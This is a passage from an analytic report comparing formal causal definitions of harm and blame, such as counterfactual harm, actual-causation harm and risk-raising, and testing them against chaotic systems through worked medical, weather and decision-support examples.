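The difference in expected harm between the treatments depends on how the potential outcomes are coupled. If survival under treatment 1 were independent of survival without treatment, and both rates stayed the same, treatment 1's expected harm would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as treatment 2's. Treatment 2's expected harm would not change, because its outcome is already independent of the untreated one, since whether a patient is allergic is unrelated to whether she is robust.

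Richens and colleagues describe this kind of independence as the standard assumption that lets researchers move from harms to risks in clinical trials. Under independence, the harm to a patient who dies after treatment is the survival rate in the untreated group. The expected harm can then be calculated from the two separate rates alone, though it still isn't a rise in risk. In the example just given, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0.1 even though it cuts mortality from 50% to 20%.

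Real treatments would lie between the two extremes. The disease might act in a stable way while later accidents depend on chaotic events. Suppose that everyone who survives the disease then faces a further risk r of a fatal accident, and that any difference in treatment scrambles who has one. The following figures add this assumption to the original model, with a sugar pill for comparison:

| Later accident risk r | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Harm of a sugar pill |
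|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.103 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

With a 1% accident risk, treatment 1 still scores clearly better on the measure, although neither it nor the sugar pill is harmless any more. With a 50% risk, as there might be over decades of follow-up, scrambled accidents account for most of the harm of both drugs. Whether treatment 1 counts as harmless therefore depends on the length of the follow-up.

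### Is the verdict merely unfamiliar?

A defender of the definition can accept all these results. The man in Galway is almost certainly worse off because the woman opened the window, and that is what the definition means by harm. On this view, the only reason we don't say such things is that nobody can trace the path from the window to the branch. The defender can add that harm differs from blame and the woman could not have foreseen the accident. The expected benefit is as large as the expected harm, so the verdict gives her no reason to leave the window shut.

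We can test the claim about unfamiliarity by imagining a perfect simulation of the atmosphere that shows the branch would have missed the man if the window had stayed shut. Most people would probably then agree that he was worse off because she opened it. This supports the defender, since the counterfactual seemed odd only while nobody could check it.

But the simulation would very probably show the same about the neighbour's car door, and about nearly everyone else who moved that morning. Even without a simulation, the woman has harmed the man to degree 0.99, while a poisoner who kills somebody who would certainly have lived has harmed him to degree 1. Intention and foresight distinguish the two cases, as the defender says, but the degrees of harm are almost the same. Richens and colleagues introduced the measure to separate deaths due to the doctor from deaths due to the disease, but in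 a mixing system it attributes nearly every rare misfortune to nearly every earlier agent.

Another problem is that the harm depends on the choice of default. Suppose the woman leaves the window shut but scratches her head. In a model with only two actions, open and shut, she has taken the default, so the harm is zero. But moving her hand also disturbs the air, and after enough time this changes the storm as much as opening the window would. In a finer model whose default is sitting perfectly still, scratching her head is therefore as harmful as opening the window. If the finer model is the right one, every sequence of movements she could make that morning is equally harmful except one, and nothing about her situation singles that one out as the default.

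The argument from equal benefits works only for an agent who weights harms and benefits equally. Richens and colleagues recommend a *harm-penalized utility*, which gives harms more weight, so equal harms and benefits no longer cancel.

The defender is therefore right that the man would have been better off, but this doesn't show that the formula measures what people care about when they ask who harmed him. It seems to do so in the treatment example because the hidden traits stay the same whichever drug the doctor gives. Chaos removes that stability, but the formula still gives large numbers.

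### Harm over a short causal chain

The definition works better when little can happen between the action and the outcome. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) applies it to software that helps experts make classifications, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a skin condition. The software narrows the possible labels to a shortlist, called a *prediction set*, from which the expert must choose. This can raise average accuracy, but it causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone chooses wrongly from the shortlist.

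A machine-learning classifier scores every label, and a threshold λ between 0 and 1 determines the length of the list. The list always includes the top-scoring label, plus any other label that scores at least 1 − λ. It has one label at λ = 0 and every label at λ = 1, where the expert is effectively working alone. In the causal model, one noise term determines the case and its true label, and another represents the individual expert. The counterfactual keeps both noise terms fixed and changes only the threshold.

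Straitouri and colleagues reverse the comparison that Richens and colleagues make. They start from the answer an expert actually gave without the software and ask whether she would have got it wrong with the shortlist. In both versions, the average harm is the probability that the expert would be right alone and wrong with the shortlist. Starting from answers given alone lets researchers measure this harm without deploying a system that might be harmful.

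Those answers don't show what the same expert would have done with a shortlist, so the researchers need a further assumption. One option is *counterfactual monotonicity*, the assumption that an expert who picks the right label from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that included it. The software can then harm only by leaving out the right label, so its average harm is the share of cases in which the expert is right unaided and the right label is missing from the shortlist. No experiment can check this assumption, because it compares two answers by the same person to the same case under the same circumstances.

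The weaker *interventional monotonicity* requires only that the probability of success be at least as high with the shorter list. Experiments can check this assumption, but it gives a range for the harm instead of a single figure. The lower end is the same share as before. The upper end adds the cases in which the expert is wrong when working alone and the shortlist contains the right label.

For example, suppose an expert working alone labels 800 of 1,000 cases correctly, and the shortlist omits the right label in 30 of those 800. Of the 200 cases she gets wrong, the shortlist contains the right label in 150. The average harm is then 3% under the stronger assumption and between 3% and 18% under the weaker one.

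Straitouri and colleagues used these results to choose thresholds that keep average harm below a limit the user sets. They tested the method on human predictions from two earlier studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

The stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, rules out the kind of scrambling that chaos produces. Suppose the shortlist always contains the right label and raises an expert's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the shortlist never causes harm. If her answer with the shortlist were instead independent of her answer alone, she would be right alone but wrong with the shortlist in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, with the same accuracy figures. Independence is implausible here because the same expert judges the same case, and her knowledge influences both answers. Over eight weeks of weather, nothing comparably stable influences whether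 a particular branch falls.

### How far behaviour bounds harm

When nobody knows the causal model, the two separate success rates still limit the expected harm. Let p be the probability of a good outcome under the action and q the probability under the default. The standard bounds are

max{0, q − p} ≤ E[h | a] ≤ min{q, 1 − p}

The harm is at least as large as any fall in the success rate when the action replaces the default. It cannot exceed the share of people who would have done well under the default, or the share who do badly under the action. For both treatments, the success rate is p = 0.8 under the action and q = 0.5 under the default, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. For the push in the doubling example, both rates are 0.99, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.01. Its actual value is 0.0099, close to the maximum.

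Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the true harm is unknown, since an agent that does so will never exceed its permitted ratio of harm to benefit. For rare misfortunes, this amounts to treating every act that leaves their probability unchanged as though its effects were chaotic. If the background risk is 1%, an act that affects nobody is assigned a harm of 0.01.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a related question about AI systems, in which an observer wants to know how much harm a decision causes according to the agent's own internal causal model. The observer cannot see this model. They assume that the agent chooses whatever maximizes expected utility according to the model, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the distribution of results for every decision in the environment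 the observer has watched.

Bellot and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour narrows the range of possible answers. They contrast this with *counterfactual fairness*, which asks whether a person would have fared equally well had she belonged to a different group. For counterfactual fairness, the range always has a width of 1, so the agent's behaviour can never show that the agent is even close to fair by its own model.

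However, their printed formula for harm seems to contain a mistake. In the notation above, it places harm between max{0, p + q − 1} and min{p, q}. For the two treatments this gives 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes the true values of 0 and 0.1. Their proof correctly defines harm as doing well under the default and badly under the decision, but then uses the bounds for doing well under both. The conclusion that behaviour limits harm still holds with the standard bounds.

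If the default was available and the agent chose the option with the highest expected utility, then p is at least as large as q, and the corrected lower bound is zero. An observer can therefore never prove from such a grounded agent's behavior that its choice is harmful according to its own model. In the doubling example, two agents might behave identically even though one has a model of the chaotic dynamics and the other has a model in which a fixed 1% of people suffer regardless. The push has an expected harm of 0.0099 under the first model and zero under the second.

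## Harm defined through actual causation

In a chaotic system, the but-for test behind Richens and colleagues' measure finds harm in almost every case. Philosophers have paid more attention to the opposite error, where the test misses harm because something else was about to cause the same outcome. Definitions of harm based on actual causation correct that error but not the one that chaos produces, and the best developed of them makes the latter worse.

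### When a backup cause is waiting

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone whose software must choose whether to bomb a camp it can't clearly identify. One of two neighboring camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack and kill all the refugees. The software considers only the refugees' expected utility, and it bombs. The camp turns out to be the refugees'. If the drone had held its fire, the rebels would have killed the same people, so the bombing fails the but-for test. Comparing the refugees' fate with and without the bombing therefore gives a harm of zero, even though intuitively the drone harmed them.

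Cases like this are known as *late preemption*: one cause acts first and stops a backup from acting. To handle them, the model has to record which process did the killing. Beckers and colleagues write out equations for a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Adapted to the refugees, with B for the bombing and R for the rebels' readiness to attack, they become:

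KB := B (the bomb kills the refugees)
KR := R and not KB (the rebels kill them)
D := KB or KR (they die)

In the actual case, B, R, KB and D are all 1, and KR is 0. Changing B to 0 makes KR 1, so the refugees still die. But if we change B to 0 and also hold KR at its actual value of 0, they survive. This second scenario isolates the bomb's effect, though it is artificial because the rebels stay put for no reason.

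### The definition of an actual cause

The modified Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause makes this move general. Beckers and colleagues restate it as a contrast. An act X = x, rather than X = x′, caused the outcome O = o, rather than O = o′, if three conditions hold:

- AC1. X = x and O = o both happened.
- AC2. For some set W of the model's variables, changing X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value gives o′, which differs from o.
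- AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause, so it only matters when X combines several events. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, but in the drone case W contains KR.

### From causing to harming

To get from causes to harms, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility u between 0 and 1 and add a *default utility* d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An act X = x that leads to outcome o harms a person if:

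- H1. u(o) is less than d.
- H2. For some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ with a higher utility than o, X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

The act *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a further condition for that alternative:

- H3. Changing X to x′ with nothing held fixed would not have led to a worse outcome than o.

The bombing strictly harmed the refugees, because holding fire would have led to the same deaths and not to anything worse.

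Harm and strict harm differ in the paper's main example. An autonomous car on a highway detects a stationary car, which it will hit in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, could take ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence instead, which injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely. Let F be 1 for steering into the fence and 0 for doing nothing, and let CH be 1 if the cars collide. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after a collision, and the default utility is 1.

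H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we change F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. The car then hits nothing and Bob's utility is 1, so steering into the fence harmed him. H3 fails because changing F alone leads to a collision, which gives Bob a utility of 0. The manufacturer can therefore admit to harming Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved round the obstacle. If he is right, F needs a third value for alerting him, which would lead to a utility of 1, and compared with that alternative the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle this dispute, and Beckers and colleagues don't intend it to. Under the definition, the disagreement is about which alternatives to include.

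#### A default utility instead of a default action

Richens and colleagues compare an act with a default action, so the default action can never do harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow the guidelines and still prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. They say the doctor has harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero. A default utility avoids this problem because it sets a standard for outcomes rather than behaviour.

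The definition also separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. A man who considers giving his friend a set of golf clubs and then keeps them hasn't harmed the friend, who had no reason to expect them. A diner in the United States who leaves no tip has harmed the waiter, because tips are expected there. The causal structure is the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it.

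### Amounts and probabilities

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the verdict into an amount. For each contrast in which the act is an actual cause, the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

and the harm of the act is the largest of these figures. Suppose the customary tip is $20, but a diner has only $5 on her and leaves $1. If each dollar is worth 0.01, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Had she left all $5, the harm would have been zero, because she could not have given the waiter more.

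When the circumstances are uncertain, the simplest approach is to multiply the harm in each *context*, a complete setting of the exogenous variables, by the probability of that context and add up the results. Beckers and colleagues think this sometimes gives unreasonable answers. They imagine that driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, that driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk, and that people who know this still want driverless cars to go at the limit. Minimizing expected harm favours the slower speed. Their solution is to pass each probability through a weighting function w:

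weighted expected harm = Σ w(P(context)) · harm in that context

If w maps one in two million to zero, the faster speed ranks higher. For a frightening new danger, such as poisonous gas, w can instead overweight a small probability. They calculate harm to a population by adding up the individual harms, with a penalty if an identifiable group suffers disproportionately.

Weighting does not help the woman who opened the window, even though her chance of injuring any particular person is small. In a chaotic model, a context includes the exact state of the atmosphere, so *every* context has a tiny probability. A function that ignored tiny probabilities would ignore every context, including those in which a poisoner kills his victim. We could group similar contexts together before applying w, but the answer would then depend on the grouping, and the definition has no rule for choosing one.

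### Why chaos passes straight through

Allowing W to contain variables can only add causes. Any single event that passes the but-for test also satisfies AC2, with nothing held fixed.

In the doubling example, the push moved the final state from 0.8 to 0.005, inside the danger zone. The push and the misfortune both happened (AC1), removing the push avoids the misfortune (AC2), and the push is a single event (AC3). If the misfortune has utility 0, and its absence and the default both have utility 1, then the victim is below the default (H1), would have been better off without the push (H2), and so would not have been worse off without it (H3). The push therefore strictly harmed him, by 1, the same amount as for a murder. If the only alternative is not pushing, the expected harm is the same as on Richens and colleagues' measure.

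### Any alternative will do

The two approaches diverge when the agent has more than two options, because H2 is satisfied if *some* alternative meets its terms. Beckers and colleagues have a good reason for this. In one of their examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he hadn't, he would have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. If we compare the act only with what he would otherwise have done, it looks beneficial to Batman. Under H2, we can also compare it with leaving Batman alone.

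In a mixing system, however, each extra alternative gives the victim another chance of having escaped. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose that a misfortune has probability q whatever the agent does, that it has happened, and that the agent had m alternatives whose outcomes are independent of one another and of the actual outcome. The but-for route to a harm verdict fails only if every alternative would also have led to the misfortune, which has probability qᵐ. The chance of a harm verdict is therefore at least

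1 − qᵐ

The doubling example satisfies the independence condition exactly. The alternatives are no push and any number of other pushes, each drawn separately from [0, 2⁻²⁰]. After twenty steps, the resulting states are independent and uniformly distributed. If we widen the danger zone to [0, 0.5), then q = 0.5, and the chance of a harm verdict is 50% with one alternative and 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%, with ten.

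| Probability of the misfortune | 1 alternative | 10 alternatives | 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |

With many alternatives, even a common misfortune almost always counts as harm. The woman could have opened the window a little wider or a second later, so the number of alternatives, m, is enormous. If the push could have been any size in its range, some size would certainly have avoided the misfortune. Before anybody acts, the expected harm is q(1 − qᵐ), which approaches q as m grows. Expected harm then equals the full background risk for every option, so it can't be used to rank them.

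Limiting the model to two actions doesn't necessarily help, because AC2 also allows any choice of W. In a detailed model of the atmosphere, we could shut the window while holding the temperature over Limerick next Tuesday at its actual value. This gives a slightly different history from just shutting the window, and after some weeks the two histories are unrelated. Each choice of variables to hold fixed therefore acts much like another alternative. Beckers and colleagues show that checking for harm probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect most practical models to be small, but a detailed weather model is large.

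#### A drug that fails and a drug that kills

The same effect appears without chaos in the two treatments with equal survival rates. Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0 and 10% on Richens and colleagues' measure. Treatment 2 causes the deaths of all 20% of patients who die after taking it, including some whom the disease would otherwise have killed. The 20% who die after treatment 1 die of the disease, but 80% of them would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of patients.

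By Richens and colleagues' standard, all of that 16% are false positives, since these patients would have died without treatment. Beckers and colleagues reply that "no treatment" is the wrong default, because under it a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody. On their own definition, and with their assumption that the effects are independent, leaving patients untreated harms 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 46% of them.

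This is a fair objection to a default of no treatment, but it doesn't justify the 16%. Suppose a pharmacy adds another drug with the same success rate as treatment 2 and independent effects. The harm of treatment 1 rises to 0.2 × (1 − 0.2²) = 19.2%, and a further such drug raises it to 19.8%, while the harm of treatment 2 stays at 20%. As more such drugs are added, the definition gradually stops distinguishing a drug that fails from one that kills, although neither drug has changed.

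### Could a default or a norm filter the verdicts?

The default utility removes some of the verdicts that chaos produces. If the woman had moved differently that morning, somebody in Galway might have won a lottery that he actually lost. H1 prevents this from counting as harm, since nobody's default is a lottery win.

The default utility d doesn't prevent the injury to the man hit by the branch from counting as harm, because people ordinarily expect to get home unhurt. If we lowered d enough to exclude his injury, we would also exclude the same injury from a deliberate blow, because d applies to outcomes however they came about. Setting d to his expected utility beforehand, 0.99 given a 1% risk of injury, only reduces the harm from 1 to 0.99.

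We could instead add a normality condition to the definition of harm, which has none. One version would accept only normal alternatives as contrasts. This would rule out bizarre comparisons, but leaving a window shut is normal, so the woman would still have harmed the man. A stricter version would also require the act itself to be abnormal. The woman's act would then not count as harm, but neither would that of the doctor who followed the guidelines and caused an allergic reaction, which Beckers and colleagues regard as a plain case of harm. The stricter version would also still count it as harm if someone did an uncharacteristic cartwheel in the street eight weeks before the storm.

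A modeller could also leave out most of the alternatives. Beckers and colleagues accept that such choices are open to argument. Whether a rescuer harms a drowning person by breaking their arm depends partly on whether the model includes a way of pulling them out uninjured. But even if shutting the window is the only alternative in the model, the woman almost certainly harmed the man. The modeller could avoid that verdict only by leaving out the window's real effect on the weather.

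### Equations that allow several outcomes

All these definitions assume that the background noise settles what would have happened. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drops this assumption by letting an equation give a set of possible values. Suppose a disease always kills untreated patients, while treated patients may or may not recover. With X for treatment and Y for recovery,

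Y ∈ {0, 1} if X = 1, and Y = 0 if X = 0.

When a patient goes untreated and dies, some noise term in a standard SCM must already determine whether treatment would have saved her. Beckers finds this unrealistic, and in his model she might or might not have recovered if treated.

To evaluate a counterfactual, he first replaces the set of possible values with the value that occurred, but only for the inputs that occurred. He calls the result the *actualized refinement*. Then he changes the action and collects every outcome the equations still allow. Without the first step, setting an action to the value it already had could change the outcome.

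*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses these models to give a new definition of actual causation. An outcome *counterfactually depends* on an act if the outcome might have been different had the act been different. The act is an actual cause if the outcome counterfactually depends on it in some *structural simplification* of the model. A simplification removes arrows so that some variables no longer influence others, and it replaces the lost influence with extra possible values. It must still agree with what the remaining causes actually produced.

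For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If we remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle, the bottle shatters if Suzy hits it and may or may not shatter if she doesn't. Her throw is therefore a cause, because without it the bottle might have survived. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing any arrow we are allowed to remove disconnects his throw from the bottle.

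Beckers argues that statements about actual causes help people learn and communicate the structure of a causal model. He derives this definition from that function rather than from intuitions about examples.

#### Applying this to the doubling example

The result depends on how much of the example the model includes. If it includes the starting value X(0) and the size of the push E, the equation gives a single outcome for each input. In that case, no simplification adds anything, and the push still causes 99% of the misfortunes that follow it.

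If the model leaves out X(0) and E, only M ∈ {0, 1} remains, with or without the push, where M = 1 is the misfortune. After a push and a misfortune, the refinement sets M to 1 for the case with the push but still allows both values for the case without it. The push therefore counts as a cause of every misfortune that follows it, because the standard requires only that the victim might have escaped without the push. This would also hold if the misfortune had a probability of 60%, or at T = 0, when the push almost never matters.

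The verdict also depends entirely on including an arrow from the push to the misfortune. Without the arrow, the refinement sets M to 1 regardless of the push, so the push causes nothing. Experiments can't decide between the two versions, because both allow the same outcomes under every intervention. Beckers makes this point with a patient and two treatments that each work sometimes. Only a counterfactual fact would establish the arrow, for example that a patient who died after one treatment might have recovered after the other. In the doubling example, we know the arrow exists because we know the dynamics.

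Beckers also attaches probabilities to the possible values. In a model with no noise variables, the probability that a patient would recover if treated and die if untreated is the recovery rate with treatment times the death rate without it. This treats the two outcomes as independent. Applied to the push, the same rule gives 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which is correct from step 20 onwards. At T = 0 the rule still gives 0.0099, but the true figure is 0.0000005. Beckers calls the absence of noise variables a very strong assumption that needs careful justification, which twenty doublings provide but a single doubling doesn't.

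Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, also separate *might* from *would* explicitly, by distinguishing acts that possibly cause an outcome from acts that certainly cause it. They doubt that Beckers's models can represent matters such as the order of events, and they use a logic of actions in which the environment can respond to an act in different ways. An act is a certain cause only if it is an actual cause under every possible response. The push could be at most a possible cause, because 99% of the time no misfortune follows it.

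## Harm as raising the probability of a bad outcome

The push in the doubling example never changes anybody's risk, so it harms nobody if an act harms people only by raising their risk. This is the attraction of defining harm by probabilities. But a person's risk depends on which facts the probabilities take into account, so the same act can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Two ways to define harm by risk

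Let a be the action and ā the default. On the *risk-only* definition, a harms a person if it makes a bad outcome more likely, and the amount of harm is the size of the rise:

max{0, P(bad | do(a)) − P(bad | do(ā))}

The *risk-and-outcome* definition gives the same amount if the bad outcome then occurs, and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose a chemical leak raises the risk of an illness from 1% to 3% for each of a hundred people. Under the risk-only definition, the leak harms all hundred, including the ninety-seven or so who stay well, whereas under the risk-and-outcome definition it harms only the three or so who fall ill. Those three may well include someone the leak didn't make ill, because about one of the hundred would have fallen ill without it.

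Both definitions give zero for the push at every T, whether or not a misfortune follows, because the risk is 1% under either action. A push of fixed size would give the same result. Adding a hundred other possible pushes as alternatives would not change it either, because each would also carry a 1% risk. Under the definition based on actual causes, those alternatives made a verdict of harm almost certain.

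In a real atmosphere the two risks would not be exactly equal. Park points out that exact independence rarely, if ever, occurs in real data. Opening a window presumably raises some people's risk of injury by a tiny amount and lowers other people's. A strict yes-or-no test would count every increase as a harm, so it is better to measure how much the risk increases.

A raffle illustrates the case for these definitions. The organiser turns the drum once more before drawing a ticket, and a man loses the car he would otherwise have won. Few people would say she harmed him. Most would say she did if she could see the tickets and kept turning the drum until his was out of reach. In both cases he would have won without the extra turning, but only in the second did it lower his chance of winning.

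Park supports this view with the philosopher James Woodward's "manipulationist" account of causation, on which we look for causes because we want to know what to change to get the future we prefer. Butterfly flaps are useless for that because they don't change the odds. Park suggests that in ordinary life an effect both depends on its cause and varies with it predictably, so we have never had to decide which of the two the word "cause" requires. The same may be true of "harm". Defining harm by risk means choosing predictability, which makes sense if we want judgments of harm to help people know what to avoid.

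### Degrees of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build a measure of blame on the rise in risk. They start from a probability distribution over causal models and contexts, taken before the agent acts, so that it covers uncertainty about how the world works as well as about its present state. For an action a and an alternative a′, let

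δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad | do(a)) − P(bad | do(a′))}

This alone would be too harsh. In their example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and he does nothing. Bob's inaction raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people don't normally blame him for it. They therefore reduce the figure when the alternative would have cost the agent more. With c for the cost of an action, and N for a number larger than any of the costs, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

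δ(a, a′) · (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N

If doing nothing has a cost of 0, dying has a cost of 90 for Bob, and N is 100, his degree of blameworthiness falls from 1 to 0.1. A larger N gives cost less weight, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the size of N depend on the situation. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest degree calculated for any alternative.

The measure applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would not save the first five, but would cut the sixth person's chance of death to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

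The formula doesn't require the bad outcome to happen, so it resembles the risk-only definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend it as one part of moral responsibility, together with actual causation and intention. On this account, the woman who opened the window can be an actual cause of the man's injury and still have a blameworthiness of zero, because every alternative carried the same risk.

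Measuring blame by changes in risk can also excuse too many people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a fishery that collapses if more than a few fishermen fail to limit their catch. If each fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, he can hardly change the probability of a collapse, so each one's blameworthiness is close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them.

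If the atmosphere mixes, everybody who stirred the air on the morning of the window also has zero joint blameworthiness for the storm under this repair. A storm eight weeks later would have been just as likely if they had all sat still.

### Causes that lower the risk

A treatment can reduce a patient's risk of dying and still kill her. Treatments 1 and 2 have equal survival rates. Treatment 2 cuts the risk of death from 50% to 20%, but it kills the tenth of patients who are allergic to it and would have recovered without treatment. Both definitions still give it zero harm because it lowers the overall risk. They also give treatment 1 zero harm, so they don't distinguish between the two treatments, although the difference matters to doctors.

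*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) gives an example in which judging harm by risk produces the opposite of the correct verdict. Don Corleone orders Sonny to shoot a police chief, and Don Barzini, unaware of this, orders Turk to do the same. Sonny has the first opportunity and shoots with probability 0.9, but his shot kills only half the time. If he misses, the chief escapes before Turk can fire. If Sonny doesn't shoot, Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. Sonny shoots and kills the chief.

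| | Chance of death with the order | Chance of death without it |
|---|---|---|
| Corleone's order | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Barzini's order | 0.531 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Corleone's order caused the chief's death but made it less likely, because it led a poor marksman to shoot in place of a good one. Turk never fired, so Barzini's order didn't cause the death, though it did make it more likely. Under the risk-and-outcome definition, Barzini harmed the chief and Corleone didn't.

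Fenton-Glynn's solution is to hold some variables fixed, as the Halpern-Pearl definition does, and to look for a rise in probability instead of a definite change of outcome. An act that was followed by an outcome is an actual cause of it if we can set some of the other variables to values such that:

- the act raises the probability of the outcome, and
- the probability stays above its level without the act when we also set any of the remaining variables to the values they actually had.

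A further condition removes irrelevant parts of a compound cause. If Turk doesn't shoot, Corleone's order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45, and adding the fact that Sonny fired makes it 0.5, so the order is a cause. If Sonny doesn't shoot, Barzini's order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.81, but adding the fact that Turk didn't fire brings it back to about 0, so his order isn't a cause.

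The same method separates the two treatments if the model records what killed the patient. If the disease doesn't kill her, Treatment 2 raises her risk of death from 0 to 20%, through the allergy. Treatment 1 never raises the risk, because it either cures the patient or does nothing.

Whether the push causes a misfortune depends on whether the model includes the exact values of X(0) and E. If it leaves them out, the push raises no probability and so causes nothing. Fixing a rough description of an intermediate state doesn't change this, because resetting the state's leading digits leaves the later digits uniformly distributed under both actions. If X(0) and E are part of the background, however, every probability is 0 or 1. Fenton-Glynn treats counterfactual dependence as a limiting case of probability-raising, and in that limit the push again causes 99% of the misfortunes that follow it.

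### How finely to describe the act

Park makes the same point about the butterfly. The probability of the tornado is 1 or 0 given the exact motion of the butterfly's wings and the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere, but it is the usual low figure given only that the butterfly flapped. A critic could conclude that we can get whatever verdict we like from a definition based on probability by choosing how much detail to include.

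Part of the problem comes from describing the two options in different amounts of detail. If we compare the exact flap that occurred with a rough description of not flapping, the tornado has a probability of 1 given the flap and a very low probability without it, so the flap seems to raise the probability. Park rejects this hybrid comparison because it gives wrong answers in ordinary cases. If I toss a penny instead of a nickel and get heads, the exact toss gave heads a probability of 1, while a roughly described nickel toss would have given it one half, so the comparison implies that heads depended on my choice of coin. It also implies that someone who rides a motorcycle to work and arrives safely made a safe arrival more likely than if they had taken the bus, and that a smoker who never develops lung cancer protected himself by smoking.

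In the doubling example, the hybrid comparison does worse than the but-for test. Every victim's probability of misfortune was 1 given the exact push and starting point, but 0.01 given a rough description of not pushing. By this comparison, the push therefore harmed every victim by 0.99, including victims at T = 0, 99.995% of whom would have suffered the same misfortune without it.

Using the same detail on both sides removes these absurdities. We must still choose how much detail to use, but in a chaotic system the choice makes less difference than the critic suggests. Suppose we know the first n binary digits of X(0). If n is 20 or fewer, X(20) is still uniformly distributed with or without the push, and the risk is 1% either way. The two risks can differ only if we know more than 20 digits, or more than 50 for a misfortune after 50 steps. Similarly, we could describe to the second and the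 millimetre how the woman opens her window without changing the probability of a storm eight weeks later, provided eight weeks is long enough for differences that small to grow to full size.

Park has another objection that is harder to answer. A definition based on probability treats the butterfly's flap the same as John's sneeze in London, although the tornado depends on the flap and not on the sneeze. Park thinks it is much more obvious that the sneeze isn't a cause than that the flap isn't. Anyone who defines harm by risk has to accept that the man in Galway would very probably have been better off if the woman had left the window shut, but deny that this makes her act a harm. I think it is acceptable to say this about a raffle, and so about the weather, but it gives up the ordinary idea that harming people means making them worse off.

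### Chains of probable steps

Suppose we describe the state in the doubling example by its first ten binary digits. Each string of ten digits has a background probability of 1 in 1,024. Once we know the present string, we know the first nine digits of the next one, so each of the two possible successors has a probability of one half. The present string therefore makes its actual successor about five hundred times as likely. Given the present string, the actual string two steps later has a probability of a quarter, and the one ten steps later has a probability of 1 in 1,024 again, because none of the digits we knew remain. Each state therefore greatly raises the probability of the next, but the first state doesn't change the probability of the state ten steps later.

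Park describes the same pattern in the weather. We can explain a tornado by the difference in temperature between the air near the ground and the air above it, and explain that difference by dense cloud and warm air drifting off the Gulf of Mexico. Each stage makes the next unsurprising. But the further back we go, the more detail we need to pick out weather conditions that raise the probability of the tornado, until we need more detail than we could observe. Park accepts that if we allow descriptions detailed enough to include a butterfly flapping its wings, there is a chain from the flap to the tornado in which every state raises the probability of the next.

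This matters because some theories of causation link events in chains. In David Lewis's 1973 theory, one event causes another if a chain of dependent events connects them, even if the last doesn't depend on the first. A definition of harm that used this rule with probability-raising links would make the window harmful again. To avoid this, we have to compare the probability of the final outcome under the two actions directly, as Fenton-Glynn's definition does. His definition adds a condition about intermediate events, but it still requires a rise in the probability of the outcome itself.

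### An agent that can predict the chaos

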